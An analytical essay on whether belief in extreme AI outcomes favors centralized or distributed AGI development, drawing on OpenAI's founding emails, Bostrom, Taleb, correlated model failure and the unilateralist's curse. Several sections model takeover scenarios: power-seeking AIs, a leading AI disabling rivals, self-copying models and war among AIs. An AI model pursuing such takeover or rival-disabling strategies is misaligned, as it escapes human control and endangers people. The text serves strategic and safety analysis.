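# Does believing that AI outcomes are extreme favor centralized or distributed development?

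## What "extreme outcomes" and "centralized development" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could match people at nearly all intellectual work. Many people who build or study AI expect its long-run effects to be extreme, either a future far better than ordinary progress would bring or a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent dictatorship. They disagree about how many groups should build it.

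Two people who both think AI could end or transform civilization can still disagree about who should build it. One might want a single guarded project because the technology is so dangerous, while the other wants everyone to have it because it is too powerful for a single owner. (Others who share the premise want nobody to build it yet.) Both give the size of the stakes as their reason, but a coherent premise cannot by itself support two contradictory conclusions, so at least one of them, and probably both, is relying on a further assumption. Identifying those assumptions requires care with the words "extreme" and "centralized", because each covers several different ideas.

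### Three things "extreme" can mean

We can rate the long-run future on a crude scale, where 0 is what ordinary technological change would bring, +10 is far better and −10 is far worse.

In its mildest sense, "extreme" means that the possible outcomes are widely spread. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to 0 and a 10% chance each to −20, −10, +10 and +20. The average is 0, and the variance, which measures how widely outcomes are spread around the average, is 100. This forecaster thinks AI could lead to a wide range of outcomes, but that the most likely one is unremarkable.

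Now suppose the forecast is 50% at +10 and 50% at −10. The average is still 0 and the variance is still 100, the same as for the wide spread. But an ordinary future, which was the most likely outcome under the wide spread, now has no chance. The term *extreme-outcome belief* refers to the two-peaked case, the belief that AI's long-run effects will probably be far better or far worse than those of ordinary technological change, with little probability in between.

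"Extreme" can also mean a small chance of a bad outcome that nobody can undo. Suppose a forecast gives 90% to +2 and 10% to −18. The average is again 0, and the variance is only 36, the lowest so far, though the person who holds this forecast may well be the most frightened. A single score doesn't show how long the harm lasts. Imagine a 10% chance of disaster in every decade. If each disaster ruins one decade and people then rebuild, a century contains nine good decades on average. If no good decade can follow a disaster, the average falls to 5.9. Over a thousand years, the averages are 90 good decades and 9. Extinction is the obvious example of a permanent disaster, and the political example is lock-in, where an arrangement of power or values becomes practically impossible to change.

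People often don't specify which of these they mean. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, calls AGI the most extreme technology humans will ever create, with "extreme upside and downside". This implies a wide spread of outcomes, but not that moderate outcomes are unlikely or that the downside is permanent. The difference matters for policy because someone who fears an irreversible bad outcome may give up a lot of upside to avoid it, while someone who thinks outcomes will probably be either very good or very bad will mostly ask what shifts the odds between them.

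### Building, obtaining, deciding

*Centralized development* means that one or very few bodies build the most capable AI and decide who may use it. *Distributed development* means that many independent bodies build the most capable AI, or can obtain and modify it. These definitions involve three separate things: building the AI, access to its weights, and control over its use. Frontier developers, the organizations working at or near the highest capability reached so far, do the building. Weights are the trained parameters that make up a finished model. If a developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Control over use means deciding who gets an account and for what purposes, and being able to cut users off.

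All three can occur together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a single project under direct government control, which might monopolize the necessary computing power and so effectively ban frontier training anywhere else. They can also occur separately, as they did in 2026.

That year several American companies were competing to build frontier models, while the US government took over much of the control of who could use them. In June the government told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic won approval to restore some access to Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. In July CNBC's *The Trump administration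 is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was choosing which companies could have the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had until then made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. By October Adam Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), was describing a "de facto" licensing system. The White House had not published the framework for this system, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described as voluntary.

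The July story rests on anonymous sources, and an official disputes it. The evidence for the June order is stronger because a US official confirmed the letter, and that order is enough to support the point. It shifted control over use without changing the number of builders.

Open weights can also coexist with few builders. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the board that OpenAI release a small model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. In his email, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he reasoned that this would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to find funding. The email offers no evidence for this guess, but it describes a coherent strategy for making a model widely available while reducing the number of builders.

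The opposite combination is also possible. A single project could build the models and let many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. The research group Forethought considers this option in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought worries that a single project could stop sharing more easily than competing firms could, because it would share as a matter of policy, while they must sell to survive.

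The word "distributed" can mislead because engineers commonly use it for training that runs across several data centers, which spreads out the machines but not control over them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects this kind of training to help the leading companies get around limits on electricity and so reinforce their dominance. "Democratising" is also ambiguous. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) finds four goals under that word: wider use, wider development, wider sharing of profits and wider participation in governance. It notes that pursuing one can conflict with another.

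### OpenAI's case for many hands

The best-known argument that extreme stakes favor wide distribution is the one Altman, Elon Musk and others made when they launched OpenAI in December 2015. In the launch statement, OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do. OpenAI also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the press release reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Ariel Conn, 2015). The copy on OpenAI's own site now lacks the word "safely".

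*OpenAI Email Archives* collects the founders' emails, which emerged in Musk's later lawsuit and show how they reached this view. In May 2015 Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed better for someone other than Google to do it first. By June the mission was to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, which Altman described as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". In an interview at the launch, Altman added the main argument, that nothing can counteract a single AI far more powerful than everything else if it goes wrong or a malicious person takes control of it. When many people have AIs, the well-meaning majority can contain the rest, much as they do now.

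This argument requires that owners can control their AIs, that no AI can pull far ahead of the others, and that defenders can contain attackers. These premises do not follow from the size of the stakes.

Scott Alexander criticized the first two within days, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He argued that if AI goes from feeble to superhuman in weeks, a "hard takeoff", there is hardly any period in which everyone "has" an AI. If a safe AI also takes years longer to build than an unsafe one, a careful team that publishes its work gives it to a careless team, which skips the testing and turns the AI on, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace. Alexander granted that openness does stop anyone from turning sole possession into power if progress is slow and control is easy. But he thought that benefit was too small, because he considered even a company taking over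 the world far less bad than the likely destruction of the human race.

OpenAI's founders partly agreed with the essay. When a correspondent sent it to Musk, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, and that not sharing the science was fine. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to argue that its mission had never implied giving AGI away. Judged by the three questions above, the founding plan looks much less distributed than its slogan. One lab would build the technology. A draft of the bylaws required the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Under Altman's June proposal, five people would decide how to use the technology when it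 wasn't obvious what was good for the world.

Alexander has since revised part of the objection. In 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explained that critics of OpenAI's early plan had pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak and turn anyone who had it into a frontier lab. Training turned out to need enormous computing power, so he thinks people who download a model can use it but cannot push it past the frontier. He now calls himself neutral on open weights, partly as a political tactic and partly because of how much computing power training needs. His view of the stakes has not changed, and he still treats AI takeover as a danger that calls for action in advance.

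### Bostrom on singletons and openness

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself, and it could contain any amount of variety.

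Singletons can all solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, but they lack outside correction. A badly run state loses ground to its rivals, its people emigrate, and they can see from neighbouring states that things could be different. A bad singleton faces none of these pressures. "All the eggs are in one basket", Bostrom wrote, and with good enough surveillance a singleton might last forever. People often contrast a unipolar world, shaped by one dominant AI project or system, with a multipolar one, shaped by several. A singleton is a stricter concept than a unipolar world, because a dominant project may still have rivals it cannot suppress.

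In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked what happens if developers promptly publish their code and discoveries. He separated the control problem (getting AI to do what its designers intend) from the political problem (getting those whom AI empowers to use it for the common good). Openness seemed to make the control problem harder, because leading developers with the same algorithms would have smaller leads over one another. A safety mechanism might take six months' extra work once the AI otherwise functions, or make it run a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead could add the mechanism and stay ahead, but one in a tight race would lose its lead. Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would protect humanity by restraining one another, since labs that build on the same published code may all reproduce the same flaw.

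Politically, openness makes it less likely that one developer monopolizes the benefits of AI and that a singleton forms. Bostrom treated these effects separately because a person can oppose a small group capturing the future and still want a singleton. Openness can also make a monopoly more likely. If computing power is the bottleneck, open algorithms favor those who already have wealth and political power. If the last missing piece is a clever idea, open publication gives a tiny group a better chance of adding it and monopolizing the benefits.

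He tentatively concluded that sharing safety techniques looked good, that sharing code and science near the end of the race looked dangerous, and that much depended on whose welfare counts. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today has a reason to want AI sooner, because almost 1% of them die each year.

### Does the belief alone pick a structure?

Take the extreme-outcome belief in its purest form, with one good outcome worth G and one bad outcome worth B. Write p(s) for the probability of the good outcome under a structure s, such as a single project or open release. The expected value of choosing s is

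p(s)·G + (1 − p(s))·B = B + p(s)·(G − B).

Since G is larger than B, the best structure is the one with the highest p(s). The belief that outcomes are extreme implies that G − B is enormous, but it implies nothing about how p changes with s. Suppose G is +10 and B is −10. One person thinks the good outcome has a 60% chance under a single project and a 40% chance under many, which gives expected values of +2 and −2. Another person thinks the reverse. If both consider the two structures equally likely to come about, both will report a 50% chance of catastrophe, but the first will recommend a single project and the second will recommend many.

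Real disagreements are more complicated, because "the bad outcome" includes more than one catastrophe. Suppose two people agree that moving to a single project would cut the risk of extinction from 30% to 20% and raise the risk of permanent dictatorship from 10% to 25%. If one of them thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, she will oppose the move, since the total risk rises from 40% to 45%. If the other thinks dictatorship is half as bad as extinction, he will support it, since the weighted total falls from 35% to 32.5%.

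Someone who believes that AI outcomes are extreme also needs an account of how the number of controllers changes the odds of each catastrophe, and a view of which catastrophe is worse, before favoring centralized or distributed development. Five mechanisms could provide that account.

- Separate attempts can insure one another or multiply the danger, depending on whether one success or one failure is enough to decide the outcome, and on correlated failure, in which several projects fail together because they share methods, data, suppliers or assumptions.
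- When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, the most optimistic estimate decides, so harmful actions happen too often; this is the unilateralist's curse.
- Developers who fear losing a race may cut the time and money they spend on safety.
- Wider access puts dangerous capabilities in more hands, with results that turn on the offense–defense balance, that is, whether a capability available to all helps attackers or defenders more.
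- Fewer controllers make power concentration more likely, meaning that a small group gains control over others that they can no longer check or reverse.

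## What a wide spread of outcomes implies by itself

Of the five mechanisms, the way separate attempts combine depends most on plain arithmetic. It also shows how little follows from variance alone.

Someone who maximizes expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. The three forecasts described earlier all average 0, so she is indifferent between them despite their different variances. She is also indifferent between a certain +10 and a coin flip between 0 and +20. If a project's outcome has mean m and standard deviation s (the square root of the variance, roughly the typical distance from the mean), the project is worth m to her, whatever s is.

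So a wide spread alone gives her no reason to prefer either one project or several. It starts to matter when the results of several projects combine into one result for the world.

### The average, the best or the worst

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian took three rules for how individual efforts combine from earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer and illustrated them with a city's defenses. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of everyone who builds it (summation). If the wall's height varies, the city may be only as safe as the wall's lowest point (weakest link). If the city has several walls, only the highest one may matter (best shot).

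Suppose five independent projects have normally distributed outcomes, each with mean m and standard deviation s. If the average outcome counts, which is equivalent to summing the outcomes with a fixed stake split five ways, the expected result is m. If the best counts, it is m + 1.16s, because the largest of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the worst counts, it is m − 1.16s. With m at 0 and s at 10, the expected results are 0, +11.6 and −11.6. Doubling s changes them to 0, +23.2 and −23.2. Believing the stakes are higher therefore makes the choice between one project and five more important, but the right choice depends on whether the average, the best or the worst outcome counts. Most of the effect comes from the first few projects, since the multiplier is 0.56 with two projects and 1.54 with ten.

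The same thing happens with yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose each of five projects has a 10% chance of finding a way to make AI safe that everyone else can copy. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If the 10% is instead each project's chance of releasing an AI that nobody can stop, the chance of at least one disaster is also 41%.

A real project could turn out very well or very badly, so a lot depends on whether one project's success protects people from another's failure. OpenAI's founders assumed that many well-behaved AIs would restrain a few bad ones, in which case the outcome depends on how most projects turn out. Scott Alexander replied that the most careless developer sets the pace, which would make the outcome depend on the worst project. They could disagree about this and still agree on how widely outcomes vary.

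Varian's model adds incentives. Each agent weighs its own benefit from a working system against its cost of effort. Under summation, the agent with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the agent with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, because extra effort by anyone else is wasted. As more agents with different costs join, the highest ratio of benefit to cost is likely to rise and the lowest is likely to fall, so reliability rises under summation and falls under weakest link. Both effects depend on differences among the agents, so if all the agents are identical, adding more changes nothing under either rule.

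Uncertainty about how much safety work is enough makes this worse. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants had to reach a contribution threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for one participant's low contribution. Games with small stakes are weak evidence about AI companies, but AI developers share the experiment's central problem of not knowing where the threshold is.

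### When survival depends on clearing a bar

Expected results can hide what matters most if there is a level below which nobody recovers. Suppose humanity survives when the combined result is above 0 and dies out otherwise, and let s be 1. A typical project might be bad, with m = −1, or good, with m = +1. The chances of survival are:

| What decides the outcome | Typical project is bad (m = −1) | Typical project is good (m = +1) |
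|---|---|---|
| One project | 16% | 84% |
| Average of five | 1% | 99% |
| Best of five | 58% | More than 99.9% |
| Worst of five | 0.01% | 42% |

Averaging five independent projects reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.45, so the result is likely to be closer to the mean. This favors spreading development across projects if the mean outcome is safe. If the mean outcome is fatal, a single project offers a better chance of survival, because surviving requires a result far above the mean and averaging makes that less likely.

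Variance now matters too. If s doubles to 2, a single bad project's chance of passing rises from 16% to 31%, while a single good project's chance falls from 84% to 69%. So someone should prefer more variance if they expect to lose and less if they expect to win.

A gambler who has $5, needs $10 and can only make even-money bets faces the same choice. If she has a 40% chance of winning each bet, staking everything at once gives her a 40% chance of reaching $10, while betting a dollar at a time gives her 12%, because the house edge adds up over many bets. If she has a 60% chance of winning each bet, the single large bet succeeds 60% of the time and the dollar bets 88%. More generally, when every bet has the same losing odds, the best strategy is always to stake as much as is useful. The statistician Lester Dubins (1998) showed that in discrete games of this kind, the smallest bets are optimal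 if no bet has less than an even chance.

The analogy has two weak points. It assumes the world gets the average of several projects' outcomes, when the best or worst project might decide the result. These cases differ widely in the table, where the best of five easily beats the single gamble if the default is bad. The analogy also assumes that the gambler has to play. If she can keep her $5 and walk away, bad odds are a better reason to do that than to bet big. People who want nobody to build AI yet favor the equivalent of walking away, but whether that option is available depends on politics, which the arithmetic doesn't cover.

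### Risk aversion

Most people would turn down a coin flip between doubling everything they own and losing all of it, although the expected change in their wealth is zero. They are risk-averse, because a gain matters less to them than an equal loss. If AI development can have only two outcomes, risk aversion favors neither one cautious project nor a diversified field of many.

However much people fear risk, the best structure is still the one most likely to bring the good outcome. The earlier forecast gave a 60% chance of +10 under a single project and 40% under many. A risk-neutral person scores the two structures at +2 and −2, and someone who counts losses double scores them at −2 and −8, so both rank the single project first. They disagree when there is a third option with a value of 0, such as not building AI. The risk-neutral person would then build under a single project, while the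 risk-averse person would not build.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) studied this choice between building and stopping. In his simplest model, each year that society runs an advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Another year is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption outweighs the lives put at risk. The stopping point therefore depends on how much a year of life is worth, which Jones estimates at about 6 years of consumption in the United States today. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose, and society should stop when it reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10% to 1%, or 10.

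How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then climbs so slowly that it reaches 10 only after consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, well-being has a ceiling, and society stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so the AI should never be switched on under either assumption about γ. Jones says he made up the two annual risks to illustrate the trade-off, so the sensitivity of the answer matters more than any particular number.

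A second version of the model replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption and calculates the largest risk society should accept. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the limit is 4.9%. Making consumption infinite at once raises it only to 7.1%, since people are already fairly close to the ceiling. But if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because people value extra years of life even when they have all the consumption they want.

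Jones's model doesn't include the number of developers, but it shows how a modest difference in risk between two structures can lead someone to accept one and reject the other. Suppose a single project carried a 4% risk of extinction and a field of many carried 8%, with the same 10% growth and no change in lifespans. Someone with γ = 2 would accept the single project and reject the field. Someone with γ close to 1, whose limit is about 35%, would accept either. If the two risks were reversed, the more cautious person would accept only the field. Caution makes the difference in risk matter more, but the risk of each structure has to be estimated separately.

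One limitation Jones acknowledges at the end is that his social planner treats the death of 10% of people and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, since each person has the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse, because it also prevents future generations from existing and leaves no one to rebuild. If they are right, the choice between centralized and distributed development depends partly on whether failures would happen separately or together.

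### Does the danger of ruin favor decentralization?

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, is probably the best-known defender of the view that a wide spread of outcomes by itself favors decentralization. The Dish's *Don't Get Caught In The Middle* (2014) reproduces a passage in which he and Gregory Treverton contrast the Soviet Union with Switzerland and argue that centralization replaces small troubles with rarer, more severe ones. In the Global Observatory interview *Risk and Robustness* (2014), Taleb compares this to suppressing every small fire in a forest. The fuel those fires would have used up remains, and the forest eventually burns down completely.

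Suppose the world is divided into ten regions, each with its own AI project that has an independent 10% chance of destroying its region. The expected loss is 10% of the world, the same as for a single project with a 10% chance of destroying everything. With ten projects, there is a 65% chance of losing at least one region, but the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than ten separate regional disasters should strongly prefer the ten projects, and to that extent Taleb is right.

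But the result depends on each failure staying in its region. If any failure spreads everywhere, ten projects have a 65% chance of ending in total loss, compared with 10% for one project. Ten projects become more likely than one to end in total loss once a regional failure has more than about a one-in-ten chance of spreading to the whole world.

Taleb makes the same distinction in his technical work. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) separate local harm from harm that spreads and can't be undone. For local harm, they recommend weighing costs and benefits as usual. For spreading, irreversible harm, they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action, and they don't propose having more people try it as a way to make it safe. They would therefore severely limit genetically modified crops, which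 can propagate, but tolerate nuclear power in small quantities.

Their argument about repetition supports the same conclusion. A risk of one in ten thousand looks acceptable once, but someone who takes it ten thousand times has a 63% chance of ruin. If every additional AI project is another exposure to a global danger, this is a reason for fewer projects, and perhaps for none. The argument also applies to a single project, which can take the same small risk again with each new model it trains.

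Another part of the argument is less helpful for choosing between structures. Taleb and colleagues treat permanent ruin as an infinite loss, so no finite benefit can justify any real chance of it. But a 1% chance and a 30% chance of an infinite loss are both infinitely bad in expectation. If every available structure carries some risk of ruin, the rule gives no reason to prefer the 1% to the 30%, and anyone choosing among them has to compare the probabilities instead.

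So ruinous outcomes favor decentralization when failures are contained and projects differ from one another, and they favor fewer attempts when failures spread. Taleb comes close to saying this in the interview, where he exempts the army from his dislike of centralization and agrees that self-governing cities do best under some kind of overarching empire. Which parts of AI resemble the city and which resemble the army is still an open question. A faulty model that gives poor advice to its own customers is a local problem, but a model that copies itself to other people's computers spreads the failure beyond them.

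### Correlated failure

Taleb and colleagues also discuss the investors' rule of thumb of splitting money equally among many funds so that no single mistake can be fatal. They note that this works best when the funds' returns are uncorrelated. Their example of correlated risk is the nineteenth-century potato famine, when many farmers had planted the same variety of potato and so were all vulnerable to the same blight.

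A simple formula expresses how much diversity correlation removes. If N projects all have the same standard deviation and each pair has correlation r, their average is as variable as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent projects. With r at 0, five projects count as five. With r at 0.75, they count as 1.25. In the survival example with a good default, the average of five independent projects passes 99% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.75 it passes only 87% of the time, hardly better than the 84% of a single project.

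Correlation between projects brings both the best and the worst expected outcomes closer to the average. At a correlation of 0.75, the expected best of five falls from m + 1.16s to m + 0.58s, and the expected worst rises from m − 1.16s to m − 0.58s. In the yes-or-no example, if the five projects share one outcome three-quarters of the time and otherwise succeed or fail independently, the 41% chance of at least one success drops to 18%, and so does the 41% chance of at least one disaster. With perfect correlation, five projects are as dangerous as one. Correlation should therefore worry people who favor many projects as insurance, but those who fear that any one project could cause a catastrophe have some reason to welcome it.

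Some evidence suggests that copies of the same language model make similar mistakes. *Monoculture*, in this literature, means that many decisions depend on the same or very similar models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten copies of one model into a simulated market where they forecast answers to questions. Ten honest agents had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone (70.2%), and the agents were all right or all wrong far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. The correlation between copies varied by model family, from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral.

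The case of identical copies applies mostly to a world where thousands of organizations download the same weights. That arrangement distributes control, but the shared model remains a common point of failure. Models from separate developers can also make similar errors, though the overlap should be smaller. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions whose answers had since become known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests that the causes are overlapping training data, similar methods of training on human feedback and similar architectures. If these correlations are taken at face value, five rival laboratories would guard against shared errors about as well as one and a quarter independent ones.

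That reading is too strong. Each model's error in that comparison is its forecast probability minus the outcome, so the same outcome enters every model's error. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes the general point that any claim of excessive agreement needs a baseline. Models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance even if nothing connects them. The comparison also covers only errors about world events. Nobody has measured whether different developers' attempts to make a very capable AI do what they intend tend to fail together, which is the correlation that matters most here.

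The shared causes are still plausible, and they fit Bostrom's worry that laboratories building on the same published code would reproduce the same flaw. But similarity is not inevitable. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that, for many tasks, a large number of equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. It also summarizes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who adopts it and still leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgments would. If that holds for AI developers, each may have good reasons to copy the leading method, and together they could unintentionally eliminate the diversity that would protect everyone.

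### One AI with a 10% chance, or many of which 10% are aligned

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems themselves. They consider AIs that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves, and suppose that each has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. In a unipolar world, one such AI defeats all the others, and there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. In a multipolar world with a large population of AIs, about 10% of them will be aligned. They tentatively prefer the multipolar world. They argue that the aligned minority could act as humanity's advocates, and that people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

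The argument assumes that whether one AI is aligned is independent of whether the others are. If every developer used the same method and nobody knew whether it worked, each AI could still have a 10% chance of alignment, but there would be a 10% chance that all of them were aligned and a 90% chance that none were. A large population of AIs would then have the same odds of a good outcome as a single AI.

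The argument also depends on how the minority's presence affects the result. If the value of the future is proportional to the share of power that aligned AIs hold, the two worlds are equally good in expectation, since a certain 10% share is as valuable as a 10% chance of everything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein must therefore assume that a 10% share produces more than 10% of the value. They suggest that it could, as long as a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned.

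Whether many AIs are safer than one depends on the critical mass, the number of aligned AIs humanity needs to survive. Suppose there are 20 equally powerful AIs, each independently aligned with probability 10%. If humanity needs at least two aligned AIs, its chance of survival is 61%, compared with 10% under a single AI. If it needs five, the chance falls to 4%, and a single AI is the better bet. As the number of AIs grows, the chance of survival approaches certainty if the required share is below 10% and zero if it is above. This is the same survival threshold as before, set at a different level. Someone who thinks a few aligned AIs could protect humanity should therefore prefer many AIs, while someone who thinks a hostile majority would overrule them should prefer one.

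### Attack, defense and lag

Having many developers doesn't guarantee a multipolar world, because the first powerful AI may disable its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between an attack and a defense. "Takeoff" is the period in which an AI becomes free to act and able to plan an attack or a defense, and they assume it lasts equally long for every AI. The leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The next AI begins later, by a lag, so its defense is ready after the lag plus the takeoff time plus the defense time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out. One AI ends up dominant if

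attack time < lag + defense time.

Suppose an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defense takes 3, and the second AI is 60 days behind. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the attack is ready on day 6 and the defense on day 63, so the leader wins. If an attack takes 30 days, a defense takes 3, and the lag is 15, the defense is ready on day 18, before the attack on day 30, and both AIs survive. The second AI survives only if its lag plus its defense time is shorter than the attack time. This favors the attacker, because the defender has to make up for its late start as well as match the attacker's speed. The leader wins if either the lag or the defense time alone is longer than the attack time.

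Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that both of these conditions are fairly likely. For someone who expects lags to last months and attacks and defenses to take days, their example gives at least a 92% chance of a unipolar outcome. If that is right, a policy of encouraging many developers could still end with one AI in charge and none of the advantages of a multipolar world. The fastest system would win, and it might be worse than one chosen at random because, as they mention, aligned systems may carry an "alignment tax" that makes them slightly less capable than unaligned ones.

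Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks the multipolar outcome is more likely because greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns, hardware limits how fast an AI can scale up, and the gaps between competitors are narrow. These are reasons to expect long attack times and short lags in the inequality. Millidge adds that in a world with a single dominant AI, developers must get alignment right the first time because they can't correct it later.

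More contenders also change the leader's incentives. It has to win the race against every rival at once and divide its resources among several attacks. If it doesn't know whether it is the leader, it risks being attacked while it prepares, and building a defense becomes more attractive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making attackers lose a lot if they fail and keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' strength, as well as giving defenders a head start.

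### Conflict among many AIs

Many AIs may also fight without any of them winning, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat as the main danger in the position they defend. Humanity could be a casualty of these wars even if many of the AIs were friendly. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which favors giving multipolar scenarios more attention, lists permanent instability and coordination failures among their dangers. It also lists dangers of having one dominant project, which would create a single point of failure and might provoke rival powers to strike first to stop it from taking over.

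Even very intelligent systems may go to war, although war destroys things they could have divided. Bargaining can break down if each side has private information and a reason to bluff, or if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions apply. A weaker AI gains little by making concessions to a stronger one that can accept them and attack anyway. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same reasoning to conflict between AIs and people. It identifies sources of uncertainty that could plausibly affect AIs dealing with each other too, since their capabilities may be hard to measure and the systems hard to interpret. The argument is weaker if AIs can inspect one another's code or bind themselves to agreements in ways that governments can't.

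A high enough risk of war among many AIs would make a single AI preferable. In the earlier example, at least two of 20 AIs must be aligned; assume also that a war among them would kill everyone. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, the 20 AIs are the better bet unless the chance of war exceeds 84%. If each has a 60% chance, at least two of the 20 are almost certain to be aligned, but a single AI would also have a 60% chance, so the 20 are the worse bet once the chance of war exceeds 40%. In this example, raising each AI's chance of alignment from 10% to 60% lowers the risk of war needed to make a single AI preferable.

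The risk from a single dominant AI is mostly a one-time risk that its values are bad, while the risk of war recurs for as long as several AIs can fight. If the chance of war stays at 1% a year, the population's 61% chance of survival falls to the single AI's 10% after about 180 years. If the AIs work out a stable peace in the first decade, the population keeps most of its advantage. The comparison therefore depends on whether institutions and deterrence reduce the annual risk, which the 10% thought experiment leaves out.

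Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge another drawback of having more projects at the end of their paper. They prefer many AIs once power-seeking AIs exist. Before then, each additional project makes it harder for humanity to agree never to build such systems, and harder to detect and disable them if somebody does. Similarly, a varied population of AIs is less likely to share one fatal flaw but harder to align with one method. They conclude that increasing the number of projects may not make people safer overall, even though it makes a multipolar world more likely.

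## Independent decisions and the unilateralist's curse

We have so far assumed that chance determines whether each project turns out well or badly. The number of controllers also matters when chance is not involved and people disagree only about what the outcome will be. If any controller can act alone, the unilateralist's curse applies, and the most optimistic controller decides for everyone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises even among people whose judgments are right on average. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined a great deal of farmland.

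### The model

Let V be the true value of some initiative, such as publishing an AI model. Each of N agents estimates V with an error that is independent of the others' errors and averages zero, and each acts if her estimate is positive. If V is negative, nobody should act, but an agent will do so if her error is larger than −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that a given agent acts wrongly is then p = 1 − F(−V). All N agents hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them acts wrongly is

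1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. With two agents, the chance that at least one does is 29%, and it rises to 50% with four, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. If V is positive, extra agents do no harm, because the group misses the opportunity only if every agent is too pessimistic.

The finding that crowds judge well applies to the average of many independent estimates, which gets closer to the truth as the crowd grows. When anyone can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether someone acts, and that estimate gets further from the truth as the crowd grows.

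### Free action, one decider or a vote

The table shows how five agents would do under other rules, given the same assumptions. It compares a bad initiative (V = −1) with one that is good by the same amount (V = +1).

| Who decides | Bad initiative goes ahead | Good initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | More than 99.9% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
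| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

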